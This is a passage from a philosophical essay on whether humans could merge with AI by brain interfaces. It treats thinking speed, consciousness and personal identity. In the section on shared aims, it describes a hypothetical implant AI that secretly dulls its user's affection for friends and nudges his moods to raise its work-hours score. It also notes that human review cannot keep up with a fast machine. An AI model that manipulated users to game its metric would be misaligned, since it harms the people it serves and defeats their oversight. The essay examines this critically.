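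That rate could also be higher than behaviour suggests. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans and meanings may exist. Nobody knows how fast it would be, but Jiang gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet the rhythms of their electrical activity have hardly changed. One possible explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, and brains must match their timing. This evidence is indirect because the frequency of a brain rhythm is not a rate of thought.

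Even if an inner stream exists, an interface could not simply transmit all of it. A word can become active in the brain's language system when someone reads it, imagines it or decides not to say it. According to Jiang, a decoded word becomes communication only once the person selects it and accepts it as their own, which takes time. More electrodes would therefore reduce errors and improve guesses about the next word, with large gains at first and smaller ones later.

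A moderate error in the estimate would not change much. If conscious thought ran at 50 bits per second instead of 10, an AI that doubled its speed every year would make up the difference in two years and four months.

### Amdahl's law

The woman with the interface might not need to think faster if a computer did most of her thinking for her. Computer engineers use a formula called *Amdahl's law* to calculate what such a division of labour gains. It is named after Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Let b be the share of the original time that goes to steps the brain must still perform, and let the machine do everything else k times faster. Then

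speed-up = 1/(b + (1 − b)/k).

Suppose a person's train of thought has ten steps, each of which takes her one second and depends on the step before. A computer takes over nine of them. If the computer is ten times faster than she is, the whole train of thought takes 1.9 seconds instead of ten. If it is a million times faster, the train of thought still takes slightly more than one second, because she has to do the remaining step herself. She therefore can't finish the ten steps more than ten times faster than before, however fast the computer is.

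The table shows the limit for other shares. The last column assumes an AI that starts at her unaided speed and doubles its speed every year.

| Share of the original time that stays biological | Greatest possible speed-up | Years until the AI reaches that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10.0 |
| 0% | No limit from biology | Depends on the machine part |

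To keep pace for longer, a person would have to halve the biological share every year. The argument for keeping pace therefore leads to replacing the brain, not just adding an interface. Chalmers recognised this when he suggested that people would eventually have to give up their biological core.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar conclusion about consent. His model assumes that the processing that makes consent valid must take place in the brain. A machine can help prepare a decision, but the brain can handle only so much information from it. The capacity for genuine consent therefore has an upper limit, while AI's ability grows exponentially. Kitamura concludes that brain-machine interfaces alone cannot compete with advanced AI and proposes combining them with brain organoids,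 pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

The ceiling follows almost directly from the assumption about where consent takes place, and an advocate of merging could reject that assumption. The proposed organoids might add capacity, but they would not make anyone think faster. They consist of ordinary neurons, so a step that depends on the previous one would take as long as before.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a fixed amount of thinking can be done, but the woman could instead use the machine to do more thinking in the same time. While she spent one second on a decision, the computer might compare a million designs and show her the best few. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, and a short instruction can achieve a great deal if the machine already has the context. Managers direct large organisations this way. But she would have to understand the options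 well enough to choose sensibly, and she could give the same instructions by telephone, without merging with the machine. This might let her stay in charge of an AI, but it would not make her as intelligent as it is.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil would deny that any of the steps has to stay biological, because he considers the machine part of a merged mind as much a part of the person as the neurons. On his view, if that part runs a million times faster than neurons, the person thinks that much faster too. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore more damaging to Musk's argument, which is about getting thoughts out of the brain, than to Kurzweil's.

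However, a machine part that outgrew the brain would not be enough on its own to let a merged mind keep pace with AI. If every thought had to pass through the neurons at some point, they could still take up most of the time, even if they supplied only a tiny share of the mind's capacity. Similarly, an airport with a hundred gates but one passport officer can let passengers in only as fast as the officer can check them.

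Kurzweil's reply works only if most of a person's thinking proceeds without waiting for neurons. The biological brain would then receive the results afterwards, perhaps in summary, or not at all. This is uncomfortably close to having an assistant whisper answers through an implant, and it is a philosophical question whether such thoughts would belong to the person. In practice, someone who does nearly all of their thinking without neurons has already replaced most of their brain's work. Kurzweil accepts this, but it should worry anyone who hopes to match AI while still thinking mainly with the brain they were born with.

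### Bostrom's doubts about interfaces

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers brain interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence, partly because the surgery can cause infection, bleeding and mental decline, while a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body.

He also argues that people already have excellent senses. The eyes send the brain far more data than it can use. *Vision* (2025) puts the flow from the retina at about one megabyte per second, of which people can recognise only about 40 bits. The slow step is understanding the data, and an implant that delivered more would add to a supply that the brain already discards almost entirely.

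Bostrom also objects that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas two computers can exchange a file because both use the same format. The pattern of activity that means "justice" in one person's brain may mean nothing in another's. He considers whether a brain could learn to use an implant, much as a baby learns to interpret signals from its eyes, but doubts that this would gain much, because a brain can also adapt to information that arrives through the senses.

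The lack of a shared code complicates Kurzweil's hope that people will download knowledge. Jiang explains that physical skills would be especially hard to transfer because a pianist's brain activity suits one particular pair of hands, with their own size, strength and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying that activity into someone else's brain would not make them a pianist. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could transfer facts and concepts, so a person who downloaded French might conceivably receive the vocabulary but would still have to practise the pronunciation.

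Bostrom's first two objections apply mainly to a device that connects a brain to an ordinary computer. They are weaker against Kurzweil's artificial neocortex, which is supposed to do new thinking, not just deliver data. But the lack of a shared code is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, because his artificial levels would have to fit each user's brain at a vast number of places.

### Would the interface arrive in time?

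Even a perfect interface would be of little use if it arrived long after AI had surpassed humans. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. If implants keep advancing at the pace they have since the first BrainGate patient, a connection between the neocortex and the cloud would still be in trials in 2048. An AI that matched human speed in 2032 and doubled its speed every year would by then be about 65,000 times faster than a human, so the first merged humans would start very far behind it.

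The objection is weaker if AI develops slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert doesn't expect AGI, on a more demanding definition, until 2050, which would leave more than two decades to develop interfaces. But Kurzweil can't use this defense, because he expects human-level AI in 2029 and the merger only later.

If superhuman AI invented the interface, as Kurzweil expects, people would have to trust it to design the devices in their heads before a merger could protect them. Governments could instead hold back AI until the interfaces were ready. But if they could enforce the delay for decades, they would already be able to control AI without merging, so the merger would no longer be urgent.

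### Would a merged AI share human aims?

Some advocates hope that merging would also make AI safe. In their view, an AI that was part of a person's mind would have the same goals as that person, so there would be no separate machine to fear.

*Position* (2026) proposes a more cautious version, in which people treat AI as part of the self instead of as a tool or a companion. The person and the AI would regulate each other's thinking. Properly arranged, this might reduce the risk that the AI pursued the wrong goals, because the person would stay actively in control. But *Position* also names several ways the arrangement could fail, including misattribution, in which people lose track of which thoughts came from them and which from the AI, and "cognitive surrender", in which they stop thinking for themselves.

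Connecting an AI to a brain does not by itself change the AI's goals. Suppose a man asks his implant to help him concentrate, and its developers score it by how many hours he works. It might learn that he works longer when he feels less affection for his friends, and gradually dull that affection. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns of this kind of failure. An AI with access to neural activity could nudge a user's moods or choices to improve its own score, and the user might not notice, or might invent reasons for choices the AI had caused.

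The man and his implant would then agree about how he should spend his time, but only because the implant had changed him. Agreement between a person and a merged AI is therefore poor evidence that the AI is safe. An ordinary chatbot can also manipulate people, but its users can close the window, sleep on its advice and ask a friend. Someone whose implant affects their judgement may have no independent judgement left to check it with. Criminals and governments could also influence what a person felt or wanted just by breaking into the implant's software.

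Safety also conflicts with speed. The human part of a merged mind can restrain the machine part only if it has time to consider what the machine proposes. If the machine makes a thousand decisions a second and the person can review one, the machine must either spend almost all its time waiting or make 999 of every thousand decisions without review. An interface might help a little by detecting the brain's response to an error before the person can speak. But this response is not a considered decision, and people are often alarmed by good ideas. A merged mind would therefore fall behind AI systems that have no human check unless it dropped its own, and with it the safety that merging was supposed to provide.

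Even if every merger worked perfectly, merging would align only the AI systems connected to a person. A company or an army could still run a competing AI that had no human part.

Humans also have no single set of aims for AI to share. A machine that adopted a dictator's aims would be perfectly aligned with him and very dangerous to everyone else. Even one person wants incompatible things. If a smoker wants both to have a cigarette and to quit, an implant that can alter desires could act on either desire by removing the other.

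Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has questioned the whole strategy. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably gone wrong somewhere. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore allows them to correct it. If this works, people will be safe without implants, which could make a failure worse by giving the AI direct access to their brains.

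Russell's remark does not rule out merging for other reasons, such as curiosity or the wish to recover a lost ability. It also leaves one safety argument for merging. If somebody else has already made the mistake of building a dangerous AI, people with enhanced minds might be better at stopping it. But they would need their interfaces before that AI existed, and they would need trustworthy AI to run on those interfaces.

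## Would a merged mind still be conscious?

Merging can benefit people only if they still experience something afterwards. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the feeling of embarrassment. Suppose the artificial parts of a merged mind worked perfectly but supported no experience. The resulting being would still behave normally, even laughing at jokes. Philosophers call such a being a *zombie*. According to Chalmers (2014) in *Mind Uploading*, someone who survived only as an unconscious upload would arguably not exist at all.

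How much consciousness a person could lose depends on the kind of merger. If computers in the cloud only add to a healthy neocortex, the neurons presumably go on producing experience as before, and at worst the new part contributes none. But if chips replace the neurons on which consciousness depends, or a computer runs a copy of a brain that no longer exists, experience could end completely. Kurzweil's plan starts by adding to the brain, but people who wanted to keep pace with AI would have to let machines do nearly all of their thinking, so they would need to know whether machines can have experiences.

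### Functionalism and biological naturalism

*Functionalism* is the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that causes distress, wincing and attempts to escape. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. *Computational functionalism* adds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Kurzweil needs this stronger claim because he expects most of a merged mind to run on computers.

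*Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties of the brain that computation alone does not reproduce. On this view, consciousness is like digestion. A program can model every chemical reaction in a stomach without digesting anything. Functionalists think consciousness is more like arithmetic. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add.

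Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons. Since he knows of no difference in principle between the two, he thinks we should assume by default that both can be conscious. A biological naturalist could reply that even if we can't explain consciousness in either, we have better evidence for it in brains, because each of us knows of at least one conscious brain and nobody knows of a conscious chip.

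### Searle's review and Kurzweil's reply

The philosopher John Searle, who named biological naturalism, reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He accused Kurzweil of mistaking the simulation of a mind for its duplication. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) illustrates the distinction with a computer model of a volcano, which will never erupt however accurate it becomes.

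Searle also used his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it lists as a reply and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that following rules for manipulating symbols, which is all a computer does, isn't enough for understanding. If he is right, a computer that ran a copy of someone's mind would say the right things without understanding them.

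Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked a "distorted caricature" of his book. In a longer reply, which Angelica (2001) excerpted in a mailing-list post, he argued that Searle's reasoning would also prove that human brains understand nothing. No single neuron understands Chinese, but billions of neurons together make up a Chinese speaker, so the ignorance of the man in the room doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Searle's usual answer is that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not know what the symbols meant.

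Searle relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but the size of the task makes this intuition less trustworthy. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. A man doing one calculation a second would need more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) complains more broadly, in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, that Searle's argument reveals a conflict between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the new sciences of mind.

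Kurzweil's reply doesn't prove that computers can be conscious. Searle thinks brains produce consciousness through their particular biology, which a computer would lack. He never claimed that they understand by manipulating symbols. Kurzweil admits, in a passage of his 2005 book that Agar quotes, that science cannot completely settle questions about consciousness through "objective measurement and analysis".

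### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers asks what a man would experience as tiny devices replaced his neurons one by one until none were left. Each device sends exactly the signals its neuron would have sent, so the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the man behaves just as he would have without the replacements. If he said he was conscious at the start, he will still say so at the end.

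There are three possibilities for his experience: it disappears suddenly, it fades away, or it stays.

Suppose a patient's conscious experience disappears suddenly when surgeons replace one region of his brain. They could repeat the experiment and replace that region in ten smaller steps. His experience would then either fade over several steps or still disappear at one of them, in which case the surgeons could divide that step into ten again. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so eleven rounds of division would get from the whole brain to less than one neuron. If his experience still disappeared suddenly, a rich conscious life would have depended on a single neuron or part of one. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.

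If the man's experience faded gradually, then halfway through he might see only in black and white, or hear nothing while still seeing. But he would still praise the colours of a sunset and enjoy music. He would presumably believe that he saw the colours, because the processes that produce his judgements would work as they always had. He would be conscious but completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers considers this implausible too, and concludes that experience would most probably remain throughout.

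A related argument concerns whether the man's experiences would stay the same. Suppose he has both a biological circuit for seeing colour and a silicon duplicate, with a switch between them. If the duplicate produced blue experiences where the original produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would make his experience alternate between red and blue. He would never notice, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain. Chalmers takes this as a reason to think the two circuits would produce the same experiences.

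The philosopher Ned Block objects that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, replacing neurons would change the man's experience whether or not he noticed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth endorses this objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), and points out that people can undergo a change in experience without experiencing it as a change.

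People can be wrong about what they experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. But they also walk into furniture, and the damage often affects their judgement in other ways. The man in Chalmers's example is wrong only about his own experience, which is much stranger. Biological naturalists have to accept that such a case is possible, but they can do so without contradiction, so the argument doesn't refute them.

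Other critics doubt that anyone could build the devices. Seth describes work by the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that silicon parts could not do everything that neurons do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Neurons also appear to produce some spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. To reproduce those spikes, a chip would have to simulate the metabolism of the neuron it replaced.

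If the replacements behave differently from neurons, the man's behaviour may change, and it is then less strange to suppose that his experience changes too. Chalmers accepts that his argument assumes the duplicates are possible. Small errors might not matter, since people stay conscious through fevers, strong coffee and the regular loss of neurons, but nobody knows which differences would be too large.

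### Seth's case for living brains

Seth thinks people expect AI to become conscious partly because they confuse consciousness with intelligence. Humans have both, and we regard language as a sign of both, so a machine that speaks fluently seems conscious. If merging with a machine ended a person's consciousness, friends would be even less likely to suspect it, because the person would still speak fluently and have a familiar face.

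Seth argues against computational functionalism on the grounds that a brain doesn't have separate hardware and software. The same program gives the same result on any ordinary computer because the machine uses energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that they can't work this way. If they compute at all, they probably perform what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls *mortal computation*, which cannot be separated from the material that carries it out, so a digital copy would be only an approximation.

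This makes it harder to copy a brain exactly, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on the parts a copy would leave out. Seth says his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely if development continues as it is now, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

Several replies to Seth dispute the boundary he draws between living and non-living systems. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* considers it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials support consciousness, partly because researchers can combine evolved and engineered materials. A merged human would be such a combination. Seth's view therefore gives much less reason to doubt the consciousness of someone with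 a few implants, whose brain is still alive, than that of someone who exists only on a computer.

Functionalists also have a boundary problem. According to Seth, the philosopher Derek Shiller worries that a permissive functionalism could imply that a bucket of water is conscious. If someone divided the water into parts in just the right way, its movements might briefly match the organisation of a brain. To exclude the bucket, functionalists have to say what counts as a real part. One possible rule is that a part must play its role through its own causal powers.

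Such a rule could be a problem for Kurzweil. A chip that replaces a neuron receives signals and sends them on by itself. A simulated neuron in a data centre may be just numbers in memory, which do nothing until a processor fetches them. Shiller doubts that present artificial neural networks satisfy the rule. Chalmers treats the two cases alike, and allows the replacements to be processes in a computer that communicates with the brain by radio. But if Shiller is right, replacing neurons with chips could preserve experience even if moving them to the cloud, where Kurzweil wants to put most of the mind, did not.

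Speed might be a separate problem. Agar observes that many of the brain's fastest processes, such as keeping our balance or working out where a tennis ball will land, are unconscious. He asks whether there is a speed above which consciousness is impossible. If there is, Kurzweil's plan to make thought up to millions of times faster could abolish consciousness. However, those processes may be unconscious for other reasons, such as because few other parts of the brain use their intermediate results. If every part of a mind sped up equally, the relative durations of its thoughts would stay the same, and a functionalist would expect no loss of consciousness.

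### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider told Nautilus that it was too early to tell whether machines would be conscious, but that we could find out by replacing parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips. Yet in the same interview she said of uploading, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you." *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus, makes a more cautious claim that is easier to defend: if AI cannot be conscious, a chip in the wrong part of the brain would turn its owner into a zombie.

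To carry out the test, surgeons might temporarily bypass the part of a woman's brain that she needs to see colour, use a chip to perform its function, and ask her what she sees. If she said that the world had turned grey, the chip would have failed to preserve her experience of colour. If she noticed no difference, it would seem to have succeeded.

However, her report still comes from the brain regions that control judgement and speech. If the chip sends them exactly the right signals, she will say that the colours look normal whether or not she still experiences them. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident beforehand that chips can support experience. Her report gives us no reason to change that figure, because she would say the same thing either way. If a woman who had lost her experience of colour would notice the loss half the time, the same report would raise our confidence to 89 per cent.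 But she could notice only if the chip had changed the signals to the rest of her brain, which would mean that it was not a perfect replacement.

We might therefore learn more from a negative report than from a positive one. If she said that the colours had gone, engineers would first check whether the chip was faulty. If it matched the original neurons' spikes exactly, something other than spikes, perhaps a diffusing chemical or an electric field, would have to explain the change in what she said. Critics such as Cao expect discoveries of this kind. Engineers could try to add the missing influence to the next chip, but they would still not know whether a chip that passed the test preserved experience or only reports of it.

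Agar describes a similar experiment in which an implant does a person's arithmetic. When asked to multiply 5 by 5, the person becomes aware of the answer, 25, and perhaps of some intermediate steps. It would be hard to tell whether the implant was consciously thinking or just sending results to the conscious part of the mind. He compares a long series of replacements to Alzheimer's disease in someone with a perfect electronic assistant. Patients usually discover the loss when they fail at something, but a person whose implants never failed would have no such warning.

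Chalmers expects most people to accept partly uploaded friends and relatives as conscious after living with them. He thinks doubting it would seem like believing that people of another ethnic group are zombies. He is probably right about how people would react, but we attribute consciousness to other humans partly because their brains are like ours, and that reason becomes weaker as chips replace more of the brain. Kurzweil also expects machines to convince us that they are conscious and to get angry if we disagree. Agar replies that convincing us wouldn't show that they are conscious, just as a subprime lender's ability to convince borrowers that they can repay a loan doesn't show that they can.

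### Agar's wager

If no test can settle the question, people will have to decide about uploading without knowing the answer. Agar calls his argument about this decision "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if one doubts that he exists. Agar counts gradual replacement as uploading once electronic circuits have replaced the brain as the main basis of a person's psychology. He assumes the person agrees to the destruction of the biological original.

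| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You keep your biological brain | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| You upload | You live, with far greater enhancements | You die, and a machine without experience replaces you |

Agar thinks that someone who is 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right should still refuse to upload. Let p be the probability that the upload is conscious, U the value of life as a conscious upload and L the value of continued biological life. If death has a value of zero, uploading is the better bet only when

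p × U > L, or U/L > 1/p.

For someone who is 80 per cent confident that an upload would be conscious, uploading has the higher expected value only if life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times as much as biological life. That seems a modest requirement, given Kurzweil's promise to make people millions of times more intelligent.

Agar thinks the gain from uploading would still be too small, partly because he expects biological life to be much better by then. He expects medicine to stop people from ageing before anyone can upload a mind, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. A healthy person who uploaded would then be risking centuries of life.

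The other reason is that a millionfold increase in intelligence would not be a million times more valuable to us. Agar compares a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. The average winnings are the same, but most people would prefer the first ticket, because the smaller prize already buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live longer, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Few people now have desires that only a vastly greater intelligence could satisfy.

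Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that Agar's principle would forbid too much. Agar wrote in his 2010 book that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. But crossing the road also carries some risk of death, and someone who avoided every such risk could hardly do anything. Levy also thinks that uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes.

He adds that the value of a prize depends on what people already have. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives his example of a choice between £1 million for certain and a 1 per cent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might gamble. People who had already lived for centuries with enhanced minds might find modest enhancements dull and consider uploading worth the risk. Levy accuses Agar of judging the benefits of uploading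 from our point of view and its dangers from theirs.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar concedes that the size of the risk matters but thinks it is large enough, because many able philosophers have studied the same arguments and side with Searle. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a small sum if your basic philosophical beliefs are true but kills you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that *physicalism*, the view that everything is physical, is true, but he would not bet his life on it. He also thinks that conscious computers are less likely if physicalism is false, so his doubts about physicalism add to his doubts about uploading.

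The imaginary bet doesn't help much, because it offers a small reward, while Kurzweil and Agar disagree about how large the reward for uploading would be. Doubting physicalism also doesn't have to make conscious machines seem much less likely. Chalmers, for example, suspects that facts about experience go beyond the physical facts, but he still expects a silicon duplicate of a brain to be conscious.

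As for the benefits, Agar replies that an expanded mind might have values so unlike ours that we have little reason to want its life. Without that argument, the wager depends on how much a person would value being an upload. With a 20 per cent risk of death, a healthy person who expects to live for centuries and is fairly content has good reason to refuse. A person who longs for a greater mind, and would value life as an upload twice as much as their present life, should accept if they are sure that the upload would be them. If they think there is only an even chance of that, p falls to 40 per cent and life as an upload would have to be worth 2.5 times as much to them as their present life.

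### Dying people and partial implants

The calculation changes for someone who is about to die. Suppose a woman has one year left and values life as a conscious upload as highly as fifty more years. Uploading is then the better bet if its chance of success is above 2 per cent. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a terminally ill person, but says that few people will be in this position if medicine advances as he expects. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this forecast is irrelevant to a woman whose disease is still incurable. If surgeons could preserve her brain immediately after death and scan it later, she would not have to give up her last year.

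Partial implants carry a smaller risk. Agar expects people to replace peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process visual information, and to stop before they reach the parts essential to conscious experience. If a visual implant supported no experience, its owner might lose some of the experience of seeing but would still be alive. Levy objects that the brain may not divide into modules as neatly as Agar assumes, so replacing one module could affect consciousness as a whole.

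A successful first implant doesn't guarantee that the next one is safe. If silicon can support experience, none of the replacements does harm, but if it can't, each one removes some of the person's experience without the person noticing. Someone who felt fine after nine replacements would still know little about whether the tenth was safe. Neuroscientists could reduce the danger by finding out which parts of the brain consciousness depends on, so that surgeons could leave those parts alone.

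Kurzweil's artificial neocortex would leave all the neurons in place, at least at first. If Searle or Seth is right, a woman connected to it would still be conscious, but only of what reached her biological brain. She might become aware of the solution to a problem without experiencing the reasoning behind it. She would experience less of her thinking as she moved more of it to the cloud to keep pace with AI.

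## Would a merged person still be the same person?

A merged mind might be conscious and still not be the person who agreed to the merger. Suppose a man has a twin who is exactly like him, down to the last memory. The two are *qualitatively identical*, or exactly alike, but not *numerically identical*, because there are two of them. If the man is dying, knowing that his twin will live might console him, but it won't save him. Chalmers uses this example to show that an upload could have a person's exact organisation, and even the same kinds of experience, without being that person.

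The difference matters most when people think about their own future. A woman who hears that somebody will wake up tomorrow in terrible pain will be sorry, but she will be frightened if she learns that it will be her. A woman who merges with a machine to live longer needs the person who enjoys those extra years to be her, or to stand in some other relation to her that is just as good.

Numerical identity is also transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. One person today therefore can't be the same person as two different people tomorrow, but a technology that copies minds would seem to make this happen.

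### What makes someone the same person

Philosophers have proposed several answers:

- *Soul theories*: a person is an immaterial soul, or has one, and goes wherever it goes.
- *Biological theories*: a person is a living animal, or the brain inside it, and lasts as long as that does.
- *Psychological theories*: a person lasts as long as later mental states grow out of earlier ones in the right way, through memory, intention and character.
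- *Patternism*: a person is a pattern of information, so whatever carries on the pattern carries on the person.
- *No-self theories*: there are thoughts and experiences, but no lasting person who has them.

If being the same person means having the same soul, every case has an answer in principle, but nobody could tell whether the soul left with the first implant or stayed until the last neuron was gone. *Immortality through AI?* (Faruque, 2025) draws on Islamic philosophers who hold that people know themselves directly, before they have any particular thought or memory. If that is right, a pattern of information leaves out the self. It would still be unclear whether a patient would keep this self-knowledge after surgeons replaced her brain.

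Biological theories easily explain how an adult can be the same person as a baby whose thoughts she has forgotten. They differ on what happens in a brain transplant. If surgeons moved a man's brain into another body, most people would expect him to go with it, which suggests that he is not simply the animal he leaves behind.

Psychological theories of identity go back to John Locke, who tied identity to memory in the seventeenth century. Thomas Reid later objected with the story of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a beating he got as a boy, which the officer still remembered. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This breaks the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Modern versions therefore require only an overlapping chain of memories and other mental links. Patternism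 is one of these theories, but it describes the mind as a computation that different materials can carry out.

The no-self view holds that there is no self to survive a merger, so the worry about surviving one does not arise. Schneider notes in the Nautilus extract from her book that someone who holds this view might still want to merge because they value the superintelligent beings who would come afterwards.

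Philosophers have not settled this question. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Another 12 per cent thought identity was a further fact beyond biology and psychology. The survey did not cover uploading, but it included a question about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of the respondents, 38 per cent thought the traveller would survive and 31 per cent thought the traveller would die.

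### Kurzweil's puzzle and his answer

Kurzweil set out his own doubts in the essay *Who am I? What am I?*, published in Edge's collection *What Is Your Question?* (2002). He first considers the idea that he is the matter in his body and brain. But that matter turns over within weeks, he says, so he would be a different person every month. The pattern persists, like the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

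Kurzweil overstates how much of the brain's material is replaced. Most neurons in the neocortex last a lifetime, as does most of their DNA. But the proteins at the connections between neurons wear out and are replaced, and those connections seem to hold much of what a person has learned. People remain the same when these proteins are replaced, so the correction doesn't defeat his argument that a person can survive the gradual replacement of their parts.

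Kurzweil then imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect copy. In the morning they tell him that he now exists in a more durable form, so they no longer need his old body and brain. He would object, because although the copy remembers being him and could fool his friends, the original Kurzweil is still there and might never have learned that the copy existed. The two would also have different experiences from then on. So the copy isn't him, and destroying the original would kill him even if nobody else noticed.

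Kurzweil then argues that gradual replacement leads to the same state as copying him and destroying the original, with a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it must also be the end of him. But gradual replacement also happens in ordinary life. He seems forced to conclude that someone very like him is constantly taking his place, and he ends by asking, "So, again, who am I?"

The argument's weak step is inferring that two processes with the same end state have the same outcome for the person. Two cars could be identical today even though a man bought one in 1990 and has since replaced every part, while a factory built the other last week as a replica. Only their histories would show which is his old car. Likewise, a person might survive one route to an artificial brain and not another.

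In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Faruque, Kurzweil again describes "You 2", an electronic copy of a living person's brain, which he regards as conscious but as a different individual. He then describes a person whose brain is gradually replaced with digital parts. The finished brain works exactly as You 2's does, but there are never two people, and Kurzweil concludes that the person continues. He holds that identity lies in the continuity of "information and function". In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he likewise expects artificial parts to disturb our identity no more than the natural replacement of cells does.

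This answer implies that a backup of the brain would not keep a person alive, which Kurzweil doesn't seem to have accepted. In 1999, by Faruque's account, he wrote that people would one day move their "mind files" from one computer to the next, and that immortality would only require regular backups. His latest book still recommends backing up the brain. Suppose a man makes a backup on Sunday and dies in a car crash on Wednesday, and engineers start the backup on Thursday. Had they started it on Tuesday, while he was alive, Kurzweil would have called it You 2, a separate person. It is hard to see how the man's death could make the backup him instead. If continuity preserves the patient who replaces her brain gradually, the man with the backup is dead, although his family may be glad to have the replica.

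### Schneider's case against patternism

Schneider begins her attack on patternism with duplication. Her example in Nautilus comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company offers to scan his brain and transfer him into an android. Jake expects to wake up healthy, but he climbs out of the scanner in the same sick body and has to live on the moon, while the android takes over his possessions and legal identity.

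Both have Jake's pattern when the scan ends. If having the pattern were enough, both would be Jake, and by the rule about A, B and C they would also be the same person as each other. They plainly aren't, since only one of them is about to die. So having the same pattern is not enough for numerical identity.

A determined patternist could reply that Jake is an abstract thing, like a play. *Hamlet* is one play with many copies, and each copy is *Hamlet*. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses this distinction between a type and its instances to allow one person to continue in several. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a person is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, which the leading theories of identity deny. The view is consistent, but it offers little comfort to Jake. Burning one copy of *Hamlet* doesn't harm the play, but the man on the moon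 fears something that will happen to him even if the android stays healthy. Schneider's first step therefore succeeds, and Kurzweil had already conceded it in his essay.

Next she considers adding a rule to patternism that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, as ordinary people do. Jake's path runs from the laboratory to the moon, while the android starts somewhere else without having travelled there. Under this rule, the man on the moon is Jake and the android is an impostor. But then nobody could survive by uploading, so the company would have nothing to sell.

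Schneider goes too far in extending this conclusion to every kind of uploading. The rule excludes scanning a brain and starting a copy elsewhere, but it allows chips to replace neurons inside a working brain, because something with the right pattern occupies the same skull throughout.

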